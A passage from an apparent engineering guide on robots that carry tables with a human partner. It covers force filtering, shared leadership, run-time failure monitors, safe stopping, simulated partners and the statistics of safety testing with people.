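The software also ignores forces below 5 newtons, because the wrist sensor is imprecise. Some programs subtract these 5 newtons from larger forces, while others pass larger forces on unchanged. The partner has to push with 17.5 newtons in the first case and 12.5 in the second, about the weight of 1.8 kg or 1.3 kg. As a rough check, the same calculation gives 16 or 11 newtons for moving the robot without a plan at its average speed of 0.445 metres per second. The measured average force was 13.4 newtons, which lies between the two.

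Most healthy adults can push this hard, but the response takes time. The filter weakens fluctuations faster than 0.8 per second, which gives it a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 0.8} \approx 0.20 \text{ s}$$

After a sudden push, its output reaches 63% of the true force in 0.2 seconds and 95% in 0.6. The virtual mass adds another 0.08 seconds (2/25). If the plan stays at 0.5 metres per second and the robot follows its commands exactly, a sudden, steady push stops the robot after the following times.

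| Push against the robot | Deadband subtracted | Larger forces passed on unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 N | Never, the robot continues at 0.1 m/s | 0.46 s |
| 20 N | 0.51 s | 0.29 s |
| 30 N | 0.26 s | 0.19 s |

With the deadband subtracted, the robot travels another 13 centimetres under a 20-newton push and 8 centimetres under a 30-newton one. This response is fast enough for steering a table, but too slow to protect a hand close to the pillar. Because the deadband applies to each direction separately, the controller also ignores a diagonal push of 7 newtons, which is just under 5 newtons each forwards and sideways.

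A faster filter would shorten the delay but let through more of the false readings that may have fed the oscillation. Lower damping would make the robot easier to push but have the same drawback. A more precise force sensor is the better remedy because it would allow both a faster filter and a smaller deadband.

Pushing is also an inefficient way to change the plan. In the earlier example with the pillar three metres ahead, a robot on a direct path to the right-hand gap at 0.5 metres per second moves sideways at 0.16 metres per second. To reach the left-hand gap, the partner has to cancel that sideways speed and match it in the other direction, which takes about 8 newtons, or 13 if the controller subtracts the deadband, for more than six seconds. The effort could be greater because the robot would keep steering back towards its route. A partner who wants the other gap should therefore be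 able to change the planned route directly.

### Letting the lead pass between partner and robot

Software can treat an unexpected push as a sign that the partner wants to lead. *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller that does this for a robot arm carrying an object with a person, when each knows about obstacles the other does not.

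The robot calculates the total force that would move the object along its planned path. It assumes that a person who is following will supply half of that force, and plans to supply the other half, $F_{\text{plan}}$. It then compares the force it expected from the person with the force it has just measured:

$$\alpha = 1 - \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lVert F_{\text{expected}} - F_{\text{measured}}\rVert}{\delta}\right)$$

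Zheng and colleagues call $\alpha$ the trust value, but it measures only how well the robot predicted the person's force, and says nothing about the person's trust in the robot. The threshold $\delta$ sets how large an error brings $\alpha$ down to zero. The robot then applies

$$F_{\text{robot}} = \alpha\,F_{\text{plan}} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{measured}}$$

For example, the robot might expect its partner to push forwards with 10 newtons and plan to do the same itself. If the partner pushes left with 10 newtons instead, the error is 14 newtons. With a threshold of 20 newtons, $\alpha$ falls to 0.29, and the robot pushes forwards with 3 newtons and left with 7, so the partner now leads and the robot adds to their push.

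An unexpected push also changes the plan. When $\alpha$ is below one half and the push is more than 30 degrees off the expected direction, the software treats the push as a sign that the person is avoiding something the robot has not detected. It places imaginary obstacles near the person, on the side they are pushing away from, and plans around them. This interpretation is roughly right in the example with the child. Without these obstacles, the table might drift back to the right after a partner pushed it left and then relaxed, because a relaxed push fits the robot's forecast again and returns the lead to the robot.

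The robot doesn't always follow its partner. It brakes against the partner's push if $\alpha$ is low and the object comes within 15 centimetres of a known obstacle while approaching at more than 5 centimetres per second. In one demonstration, the person took the shortest way to the goal, which led straight towards a simulated wall they couldn't see. Without the braking rule, the robot helped them run into it.

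Zheng and colleagues compared this controller with one that ignored the person, using 100 random arrangements of start, goal and obstacles. Some of the obstacles existed only in simulation.

| Result | Robot ignores the person | Lead depends on $\alpha$, with braking |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 51% | 88% |
| Person's peak force, on average | 63.3 N | 53.8 N |
| Time the person pushed with more than 30 N | 5.9 s | 2.3 s |

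People still had to push almost as hard for the robot to detect it, but for less than half as long. The comparison was with a robot that ignores its partner, which is a weak baseline, so it doesn't show whether this scheme works better than simple admittance control.

Its main weakness is that it treats every surprising force as an attempt to lead. If the partner stumbles to the right, $\alpha$ falls and the robot adds its own force in the same direction. The force classifier of Al-Saadi and colleagues smooths over 0.16 seconds, but doing the same here would not prevent this, because a stumble lasts longer.

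A clearer scheme would change the plan only when the partner gives a deliberate signal. For instance, the software could request a route on the other side once the partner has pushed sideways for half a second, and confirm the change with a short vibration in the handle. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would travel 15 centimetres during that wait. A thumb button on the handle would be faster and less likely to be misunderstood, but it requires a handle that fits every load.

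### Detecting trouble and asking for help

Partners can correct only the problems they notice, so a run-time monitor can help by checking the robot's policy as it runs and raising an alarm when a failure seems likely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* counts a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in a failed run, and a success as correctly recognised only if no alarm sounds during the run. The missed-alarm rate is therefore the share of failed runs without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm.

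*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that looks for two warning signs, one of which is an unfamiliar scene. A network with fixed random weights processes what the robot senses, and a second network learns from successful runs to copy the first network's output. Their outputs match unless the scene is unfamiliar.

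The other sign is high uncertainty in the policy's actions. The monitor samples many action chunks from the policy, sorts the positions they would reach into bins and calculates the entropy. With 16 bins, the entropy is 1 bit if the samples fall evenly into two of them and 4 bits if they spread evenly over all 16. FIPER adds up each score over a short period so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm, and it normally raises an alarm only when both signs are present.

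Another monitor, which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, designed for large pretrained policies, compares two copies of the policy that engineers have trained on the same data in a different order. At each stage $s$ of refinement, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, the network outputs a direction of change $u_s$. For ideal models, the difference between the two resulting distributions of actions is

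$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s) \big\rVert^2\, ds$$

where $x_s$ is the partly refined action. Two copies that have learned a situation well will agree, even if both consider left and right equally likely. They tend to disagree where the data taught them little.

The table converts the published results into missed and false alarms. The tasks differed, so it can't rank the two monitors.

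| Monitor and setting | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both signs, sensitive threshold | 9% | 35% |
| FIPER, both signs, stricter threshold | 28% | 16% |
| FIPER, either sign, constant threshold | 7% | 57% |
| Disagreement between two copies | About 37% | 19% |

The 37% follows from the reported average accuracy of 72% over failed and successful runs, if both figures cover the same runs. In the same comparison, two older kinds of detector gave false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs because they reacted to any new scene, even ones the policy could handle.

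Suppose a carrying robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. FIPER's sensitive setting would catch about 45 of these failures, but it would also raise an alarm in about 330 of the 950 successful runs, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. If every alarm stopped the robot, the partner would be left holding a stationary table in more than a third of runs. These alarms should therefore slow the robot or make it easier to push.

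FIPER's stricter thresholds use conformal prediction to cap the rate of false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions. The cap doesn't apply to unfamiliar scenes, and it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

False alarms can become much more common when conditions change. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested FAIL-Detect, a framework that also learns only from successful runs. Its average accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures use the best of several scoring methods for each task, which an engineer could not choose in advance. When a real robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, or wipe with a towel of a new colour, most methods with thresholds set in ordinary conditions flagged many successful runs as failures, at times almost all of them. Setting thresholds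 from successful runs in the new conditions helped. A carrying robot may likewise need new thresholds for each kind of load, and perhaps for each partner.

Monitoring also takes computing time. Comparing two copies of a large policy on a real robot added 0.089 seconds to each prediction and gave 73% accuracy. Four copies reached 78% but added 0.251 seconds, during which a table moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres.

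These monitors predict whether a robot working by itself will fail at its task. A run still counts as successful if the partner gives in and walks past the child on the wrong side. FIPER would also raise no alarm if the policy sampled two equally clear paths round the pillar, because its designers did not want to treat a choice between good options as a fault. From the partner's point of view, though, the robot should then ask which path to take.

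REALM, by Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, handles this case. It draws 50 forecasts from a diffusion policy and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of human help. The person could choose between two paths, correct the movement in one direction or steer the robot remotely. The value of option $m$ is

$$V(m) = \lambda_m\,\frac{h_{\max} - \bar h(m)}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

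where $\bar h(m)$ is the average remaining entropy, $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible values, and $\lambda_m$ is lower for help that takes more effort. In the user study, $\lambda$ was 1.0 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for remote control.

At the pillar, the fraction might be 0.70 without help, 0.98 if the partner chooses a side and 1.0 under remote control. The corresponding values are 0.70, 0.93 and 0.86, so the robot takes the highest-valued option and asks which side to take. If the fraction without help is above 0.954, no request can have a higher value, and the robot carries on alone.

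In a simulated navigation task, REALM sent a request for help at 14% of the moments when none was needed. It sent no request at 11% of the moments that called for a correction and 0.4% of those that called for remote control, and it detected every choice between paths. These rates are calculated over moments rather than whole runs, so they aren't comparable with the alarm rates above. Many errors occurred just before or after the situation changed.

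Ten people then helped a robot arm pick up a workpiece, fit it into a holder and drop it into the correct bin. The robot had no camera and no information about where the piece was or which bin to use. With REALM, people needed significantly less time and gave less input than with a robot that always requested remote control. Seven of the ten preferred REALM.

This method would need several changes before it suited carrying. Coloured lights near the gripper showed participants what kind of help the robot needed, and they answered with a hand-held controller. Someone carrying a table would need to feel or hear the question and answer with a push. Once a path was chosen, the robot carried out its whole forecast before it could ask again. Hagenow and Shah also leave to future work a way for people to take over when the robot is confident but wrong. This gap matters most at the pillar, because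 a robot that is confident it should go right will not ask about the child.

### Stopping without hurting the partner

Stopping a robot arm that is holding nothing is usually safe, but when the robot and its partner are carrying a table together, stopping the robot also stops the partner's end. A partner walking behind the table runs into its edge, and one walking ahead of it is pulled back by the arms. The table of estimates below gives a rough upper estimate of the force if a 70 kg partner had to stop together with a table moving at 0.5 metres per second. Real forces will be lower, because the partner's arms bend and their feet take up part of the load.

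| Time to stop | Distance travelled | Force on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 cm | 350 N |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 70 N |
| 1.0 s | 25 cm | 35 N |

Letting go is worse, because the load falls before the partner can do much about it. If the robot releases its end of a table at a height of 70 centimetres, that end hits the floor after about 0.3 seconds. Designers therefore need to know whether the gripper keeps its hold when an emergency stop cuts its power, particularly if it uses suction.

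In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) also says that stopping industrial robots midway through an action can create new risks. He recommends that engineers define approved ways to end an action. Four such ways are plausible for a shared table.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the table still | Someone steps into the robot's way | A trapped hand stays trapped, and the partner has to keep holding their end |
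| Slow down along the planned path | The policy or a monitor is unsure | The table travels further in what may be the wrong direction |
| Lower the table | The robot can't continue, or the partner is tiring | The table can land on feet, and the partner has to bend at the same moment |
| Yield to the partner | The two disagree about where to go | The partner may steer into something that only the robot has detected |

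The gentlest way to begin a stop is to slow down along the path, if there is room. At a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a table moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, and one moving at PROACT's limit of 0.8 metres per second needs 32 centimetres. When a hand is between the table and the pillar, the robot has to brake harder, despite the jolt. A safety filter that acts independently of the policy may also impose a harder stop.

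The robot's next action should depend on why it stopped. After a disagreement, yielding is the most useful response because it lets the partner finish the job. The PROACT trials support this, since the robot without a plan completed all 36 runs, though with more effort. The robot should yield only horizontally and keep its end of the load at the same height. Otherwise, if the partner lost their grip, the robot would mistake the extra weight for a downward push and lower its end too.

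If the table has trapped someone, the robot should retrace its path for a few centimetres, or yield so that the person can push free. It should hold still when yielding could be dangerous, such as after a fault in the force sensor it needs to yield. The partner can't hold the table for long, though, so the robot should then announce that it will lower the table, and lower it slowly once the partner agrees.

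Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. In the table example, these tests would include stops mid-turn, while the partner is walking backwards, and when the table is already touching the pillar. They should also include repeated stops, because a robot that restarts as soon as its alarm clears could jerk the partner several times in a row.

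### What a supervisor with a button can prevent

In the PROACT trials, an experimenter watched every run while holding a wireless emergency stop. This is a sensible precaution in a study and leaves the partner's hands free. Some laws also require human oversight, but a person can't prevent something that happens too fast for them to react.

People take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when they are waiting for a clear signal, but often a second or more when they first have to judge whether something unexpected is dangerous. With braking at 1 metre per second squared, the table travels the following distances from the first visible sign of trouble until it stops.

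| Speed | Reaction in 0.25 s | Reaction in 1 s | Reaction in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 12 cm | 35 cm | 50 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 cm | 63 cm | 88 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 52 cm | 112 cm | 152 cm |

A supervisor who notices the table heading for the pillar when it is still two metres away can stop it. But if the robot turns towards the partner's hand from 10 centimetres away at 0.5 metres per second, it reaches the hand in 0.2 seconds, before even an attentive supervisor can press the stop button. Harder braking doesn't help, because contact happens before the braking starts.

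Supervisors also pay less attention when little happens. In the radio assembly, the robot with the short execution horizon bumped a hand once in about 160 handovers, and a supervisor who has watched a hundred uneventful handovers will probably not be watching for a bump. A monitor could alert the supervisor, but if seven out of eight alarms are false, people will learn to ignore them or take longer to check each one.

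The supervisor also can't feel the load. Two carriers pulling hard in opposite directions may look as if they are standing still. When the partner gives in to the robot at the pillar, the supervisor sees a smooth turn and has no reason to intervene. The partner immediately feels the robot's pull in both cases, so they should have their own emergency control.

Few existing devices for stopping a robot suit someone carrying a table with both hands. The enabling switch on many industrial hand controls stops the robot when the operator lets go or squeezes hard. In a table handle, it would detect a lost grip, but people also squeeze harder when a heavy load starts to slip, so they might stop the robot by accident. A spoken "stop" needs no hands, but noise and speech recognition make it slower and less reliable. A sharp push against the robot is the most natural signal, and could make it slow down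 and yield without a full emergency stop.

The supervisor's button remains useful for slower dangers, such as a child walking towards the pair from behind, a partner who is about to faint or software that has stopped responding. Supervisors should know how pressing the button affects the table, because if pressing it locks the robot's brakes, it will jolt the partner without warning.

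## Testing with simulated partners and then with people

A supervisor can't stop a contact that happens within a fifth of a second, so engineers have to find most failures before the robot works with an untrained partner. They can begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and bring in people once the robot passes.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | How well the policy predicts people it has not seen | How people respond to this robot |
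| Simulated partners | How the policy copes with thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | How real people adapt, and what they feel through the load |
| Staff with a stop device | Faults in the real hardware, such as delays and slipping grips | How newcomers behave |
| Recruited participants | How a range of people get on with the robot and its alternatives | Rare failures and the effects of months of use |
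| Supervised use | The effects of real loads, tiredness, interruptions and habit | What happens when nobody is watching |

When a late test reveals a fault, engineers should try to reproduce it in an earlier one. The container in the PROACT trials, for instance, began to sway only when a real robot held it. Engineers could check every later version for the same fault in a simulator that models the soft suction cups and the filter's delay.

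### Why recordings are not enough

In a replay test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and predicts what came next. Its outputs don't change the rest of the recording.

Yang and Mavrogiannis tested PROACT's network this way on 22 recordings of two pairs from their research group. They compared it with their hand-designed planner and with a simple rule that assumes the object will keep its current velocity. The network had the lowest error overall, but the constant-velocity rule predicted where the object would move about as accurately. The planner was less accurate.

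These errors are a poor guide to how well each method would control a robot. A robot that followed the constant-velocity rule would not start moving by itself, because its initial velocity is zero. Once moving, it would not turn at the pillar. The planner had larger errors, but it completed 35 of 36 carries with a person, as many as the learned network.

The robot's behaviour also changes which situations arise. Suppose a policy's predictions are off by 2 centimetres when the partner walks steadily and by 20 centimetres when they tug at the table. If people tug during 10% of the recordings, the average error is 3.8 centimetres. If a slow robot leads its partner to tug half the time, the average error rises to 11 centimetres with the same policy. The larger errors may then slow the robot further.

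Replay is still a useful first test because it takes little effort and quickly shows when a policy can't predict even ordinary movement. Engineers should hold out all the recordings of some people, as Yang and Mavrogiannis did when they split their training data by pair. Holding out random stretches would test the policy on people whose habits it had already learned.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

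Much of the research on simulated partners uses a cooking game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both cooks receive the same score.

Some of their agents learned by self-play, playing with copies of themselves, and others learned within a small population of agents. Another agent practised with a model of a person, a network trained on recorded games between people. In tests, a separate model trained on other games stood in for the person.

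The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected both cooks to go the same way round, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person went the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. The agent that had practised with the human model could both lead and follow.

Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones because an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects 8 points with a perfect partner gets only 1 when the partner errs.

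Sixty people then played the game, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model did better than the others in three of the five kitchen set-ups and about as well as the best in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated partner could not do.

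Tests with the stand-in also showed that a planner can fail when its model of the partner is inaccurate. A planner with an exact model of the stand-in did well, but one that used the other human model got stuck in loops. Engineers should therefore test a policy with simulated partners that differ from those it trained with.

### Training against varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practice with the human model had helped because the model behaved more variably, rather than because it behaved like a person. They thought this unlikely, but many later methods rely on varied training partners. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains many self-play agents from different random starting points and saves early, middle and late versions of each to represent different levels of skill. A new agent then learns to work with all of them.

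This population can still lack important kinds of partner, because all its members learn to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so the simulated partners all make it. An agent trained with them then spoils the plan of a person who prefers tomatoes. A robot trained only with partners who take the shortest way past the pillar might work against someone who takes the longer way to avoid a child.

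One remedy is to train agents that follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in a test with 25 people, only an agent trained this way beat the average score of an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. But *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the original agents, including those that had practised with a human model, could fail even in the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

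By late 2026, researchers were varying the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a population of agents in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with them across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

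In games with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than five other agents in both kitchens tested, although, unlike most of them, it had never trained in either. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. On 100 new layouts, agents trained in a single kitchen failed. Without the prediction task, the new agent scored lower with unfamiliar agents, which supports the idea that predicting the partner can improve training.

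However, a collision in this game only delays the players, and neither of them feels a load. There is less evidence from robot tasks. Co-GAIL, which trained with a simulated person whose strategy varied, was tested with only four people. For the table, engineers would need to vary the partner's speed, strength, reaction time and willingness to give way. They should also include partners whose goals the training score does not reward.

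### How realistic simulated people are

Simulators for robots have to reproduce a person's movements as well as their decisions. Three benchmarks for robot arms do this in different ways.

| Benchmark | Where the person's movements come from | How the person responds to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Robot Gym | 8 to 15 motion recordings per task | Waits, with small idle movements, until the robot has done its part |
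| HARP-Bench | A library of recorded movements, arranged into scripted events | Some events start when the gripper comes close |
| HRIBench | A model that generates movement from text descriptions | Interruptions follow a fixed schedule |

Human-Robot Gym, by Thumm and colleagues, includes a lifting task that resembles carrying a table. Policies trained on seven recordings of people lifting did only slightly worse on two new recordings. But the simulated person follows a recording, so the robot can't pull them off balance and they can't decide to pull back.

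*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned policies 100 times on each of 37 tasks. In these tasks, a simulated person gives the robot a cue, does part of the task, gets in the way or works nearby. The last column of the table shows the collision rate divided by the success rate.

| Policy | Success | Runs with a collision | Collisions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, an action-chunking policy | 10% | 10.2% | 1.0 |
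| Diffusion policy | 9% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| π0, a vision-language-action model | 19% | 20.7% | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA, a smaller model of the same type | 6% | 21.4% | 3.6 |

ACT collided half as often as π0 but completed only about half as many tasks, so its lower collision rate may partly reflect how little it got done. A hand-written program that was continuously given the person's location and current activity succeeded in 99% of runs without any collisions, so the tasks did not require a trade-off between success and safety.

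Interruptions are particularly hard for current policies. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best policies succeeded in 53% of runs when a person showed them what to do and 50% when the person worked with them. When the person interfered, every policy succeeded in only 10% of runs, even though they all did the steps in the right order. They often continued with their original plan after the interruption.

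Simulation can rank policies well when the robot works alone. *H2RBench* (2026) tests how well robots learn from human demonstrations, and its tests did not include a live partner. Success in simulation and success on a real robot had a correlation of 0.97 without human demonstrations and 0.89 with the largest number of them.

Results with a person present are less consistent. Zhou and colleagues trained a real robot arm on simulated examples of a person doing part of the task, and its success rate rose from 13% to 33% over 30 trials. Similar training for interruptions left the success rate at 0%. Liu and colleagues did better by combining simulated and real examples, which raised the success rate from 10% to 43% over 30 trials, including 4 successes in 10 trials of a task with interference.

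Some researchers check whether their simulated people behave like real ones. *PACT* (2026) uses ten simulated people with different personality traits and compares their daily routines with those of real people. An equivalent check for carrying a table would compare the forces, pauses and changes of side of simulated and real carriers. Until simulated carriers pass such a check, engineers should use them to find failures rather than to estimate how often failures will occur. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that safety in simulation is not evidence that a robot is safe to deploy.

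### Designing a study with people

A participant study needs at least one baseline that differs from the new policy only in the feature under test. For the table, the two baselines from the PROACT trials, a hand-designed plan and no plan, would be suitable. Comparing the new policy with no plan would show whether prediction helps at all.

If everyone tries a robot's modes in the same order, learning and tiredness distort the comparison. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 18 people built towers of bricks with a robot in three modes. The study used a Latin square, in which each mode comes first, second and third equally often. For modes A, B and C, the usual orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. But B comes straight after A in two of these orders and never straight after C, so habits that people pick up from A may affect the results for B. If all six possible orders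 are used equally often, B comes straight after C as often as it does after A.

The tower study also gave participants a new colour pattern for each mode, so they could not build the next tower from memory. However, each mode had the same pattern for everyone, so a mode with an easier pattern would look better. Tests with the table should use the same mixture of routes and loads for each version.

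Participants need unscored practice, or the study will mostly measure their initial confusion. In *CooT* (2025), another study with Overcooked, participants began with a warm-up game and could identify the agents only by the colour of their hats. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also describes hiding which method people were playing with. People who carry a table will feel differences between versions, but they don't need to know which one is new. The person with the stop device should not know either, because they might press it sooner when they distrust a version.

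A single session can't show what happens once people are used to the robot. They may learn to work around its mistakes, or they may stop watching it. A study should therefore include both newcomers and experienced users, and invite some newcomers back over several weeks. Staff can't take the place of newcomers because they know too much about how the robot works.

An ethics committee should approve the study before recruitment begins. Participants need to know that the robot may pull against them or bump into them, and that they can stop at any time without losing payment. The researchers also need to write rules in advance for ending a run or the whole study, because they may be tempted to continue if they decide only after an accident whether it was serious.

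### What to measure

The measures below cover the task, the partner's safety and the partner's experience.

| Measure | Definition for the table | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The table arrives level and on time, without a collision or a lost grip | Who chose the route and how hard they pulled |
| Idle time | Time when one partner waits for the other | Waiting while both hold the table |
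| Interaction force | Average and peak force between each carrier and the table | Harm from an awkward posture |
| Interaction work | Force times speed along the direction of the force, added up over the run | Effort while the table stands still |
| Near miss | The robot or table would reach the person within half a second at its current speed | Sudden turns towards the person |
| Collision | Any unintended contact, with its force and the body part | Light contacts that no sensor detects |
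| Intervention | Any stop, reset or help from an experimenter | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Workload, fluency and trust | People's ratings, together with timings and observed behaviour | Harm that people did not notice or experience |

Yang and Mavrogiannis calculate interaction work as

$$W = \int \lvert F \cdot v \rvert \, dt$$

where $F$ is the force and $v$ the velocity at the robot's gripper. Their version also includes twisting forces and rotation. If a partner pushes with 10 newtons for ten seconds while the table moves at 0.5 metres per second in the same direction, the work is 50 joules. If the partner and robot pull against each other with 50 newtons for ten seconds and the table doesn't move, the work is zero. Engineers therefore need to report force as well as work.

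Time to contact is often a more informative measure of a near miss than distance. Zhou and colleagues count how often the robot is within 10 centimetres of the person, a threshold they chose for their benchmark. A gripper at that distance from a hand would reach it in 1 second if moving at 0.1 metres per second, but in only 0.2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second. Counting near misses by both time and distance would also include slow movements close to the body.

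The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, measures workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers should report the six ratings separately as well as the average, because a robot that reduces physical demand may increase frustration.

Guy Hoffman, who studies human-robot interaction, proposed four timing measures of fluency: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the time both are active, and the delay between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. The delay can be negative if the actions overlap, so a robot that offers a screwdriver too early may appear more fluent. When partners carry a table, it is more useful to measure how long the table stands still and how long they pull against each other. Questionnaires can also measure whether people felt they worked well together.

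Researchers need to compare trust ratings with how reliable the robot is. High trust in an unreliable robot is dangerous because the partner may leave a hand between the table and the pillar. Researchers can also observe how often people look at the robot or grip the table more tightly when it turns.

### How averages hide rare harm

Researchers should report the highest force on the partner and how many runs exceeded the limit, because an average can hide a dangerous run. If the peak force is 20 newtons in 199 runs and 300 newtons in one, the average is 21.4 newtons, which looks harmless. Researchers should also include failed runs, since harm may be most likely in them. Yang and Mavrogiannis left failed runs out of their averages for time and force.

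Questionnaires have the same weakness. If a robot hits its partner in one run out of 100, about 94% of people who do six runs will never be hit, and their ratings will not reflect that risk. In the radio study by Xu and colleagues, the questionnaires showed no significant differences even though one version bumped more hands.

Researchers should also report results for each participant, since the robot can work well on average but badly for one person. That person might be shorter than anyone in the recordings, or hold the table where the camera can't see their hands.

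### How many trials are enough

The range given earlier for PROACT's failure rate, based on one failure in 36 trials, is a 95% interval. Its upper end is the failure rate $p$ at which only 2.5% of such experiments would produce one failure or none:

$$(1-p)^{36} + 36\,p\,(1-p)^{35} = 0.025$$

This gives an upper limit of about 14.5%. The lower limit is 0.07%, the failure rate at which only 2.5% of experiments would produce any failures. The trials are therefore compatible with any failure rate from one in 1,400 carries to one in seven.

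Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05$$

which requires 2,995 trials, or roughly 3,000. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate. If one failure occurs, the engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total, and with two failures about 6,300. They should choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives an unsafe robot more chances to pass.

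Researchers comparing two robots need about 765 independent runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%. Most participant studies are much smaller, so they can compare forces and workload but not rates of rare collisions.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, which repeated trials by six people are not. Each person brings the same height, strength and habits to every run. A common correction estimates how many independent trials the data are worth:

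$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's trials are, from 0 (no more similar than trials by different people) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.3$, 36 trials by six people give about as much information as 14 independent trials. With $\rho = 0.1$, 3,000 trials by six people are equivalent to only 59 independent trials, while 3,000 trials by 300 people are equivalent to about 1,580. The formula is only approximate for rare failures, but it shows why adding people helps more than adding repetitions.

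Some problems may not appear in a small group. If the robot is dangerous for one person in ten, a group of six has a 53% chance of including none of the people at risk, in which case repeating the tests with the same six would never reveal the problem. A group of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one person at risk.

The policy is another source of variation, because training the same network again can produce different behaviour. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) drew the agents for its 40-person study at random from five training runs. This is the right approach for comparing training methods, but engineers deploying a particular robot should first test the exact version they intend to install.

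### A test plan for the table

The following plan is for a robot that carries tables past obstacles with one adult partner. The numbers are starting points, and a heavier table or a less able partner would need stricter ones. A serious failure means an injury, a dropped table, or a contact or pull above the limits set for the robot.

| Stage | What to run | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recordings of people absent from the training data, including people working with this robot | The policy beats the constant-velocity rule on turns and identifies the partner's side at least 1.5 m before the pillar in 90% of runs |
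| Simulated partners | 1,000 runs with each of 20 types of partner, including some who resist, hesitate, change sides or let go | Success is at least 95% with the most difficult type, and the force limit holds in every run |
| Test rig, then staff | A machine that pulls on the table with known forces, then six staff with a light, padded table, including the deliberate mis-coordination tests | The table does not sway, and every stop and override works |
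| Recruited participants | 30 people, each doing six runs with each of three versions of the robot | No serious failure occurs, and forces and near misses are no worse than with the hand-designed plan |
| Supervised use | 3,900 carries by 130 people, 30 each | No serious failure occurs |

Five of the 30 participants follow each of the six possible orders. Everyone should do half their runs with the robot in front and half with it behind, because carries in the PROACT trials were 7% faster with the robot behind. Ten participants should return for four more sessions so researchers can see whether forces fall with practice and whether people become less attentive.

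This stage produces 180 runs with each version. If the new policy has no serious failures and the runs are independent, its failure rate is probably below 1.7%. A more cautious estimate, which counts people instead of runs, is that up to 9.5% of people could experience a serious failure within six runs. That is enough evidence to begin supervised use with trained partners, but not to leave them alone with the robot.

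Supervised use then provides the evidence for a rate below 1 in 1,000. The plan includes 3,900 carries instead of 3,000 because each person does 30, and carries by the same person are correlated. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$, the 3,900 carries are equivalent to about 3,020 independent trials. At 40 carries a day, they take about 98 working days.

The team should agree on these stop rules before anyone touches the table:

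- The partner or observer ends a run whenever they feel unsafe, without having to give a reason.
- The robot stops the run safely if it reaches the force limit, loses track of the partner or starts to sway.
- One serious failure pauses all testing with people until the team has found the cause and reproduced it without a person.
- Two near misses with the same participant end that person's session.
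- Someone outside the development team decides whether testing can resume.

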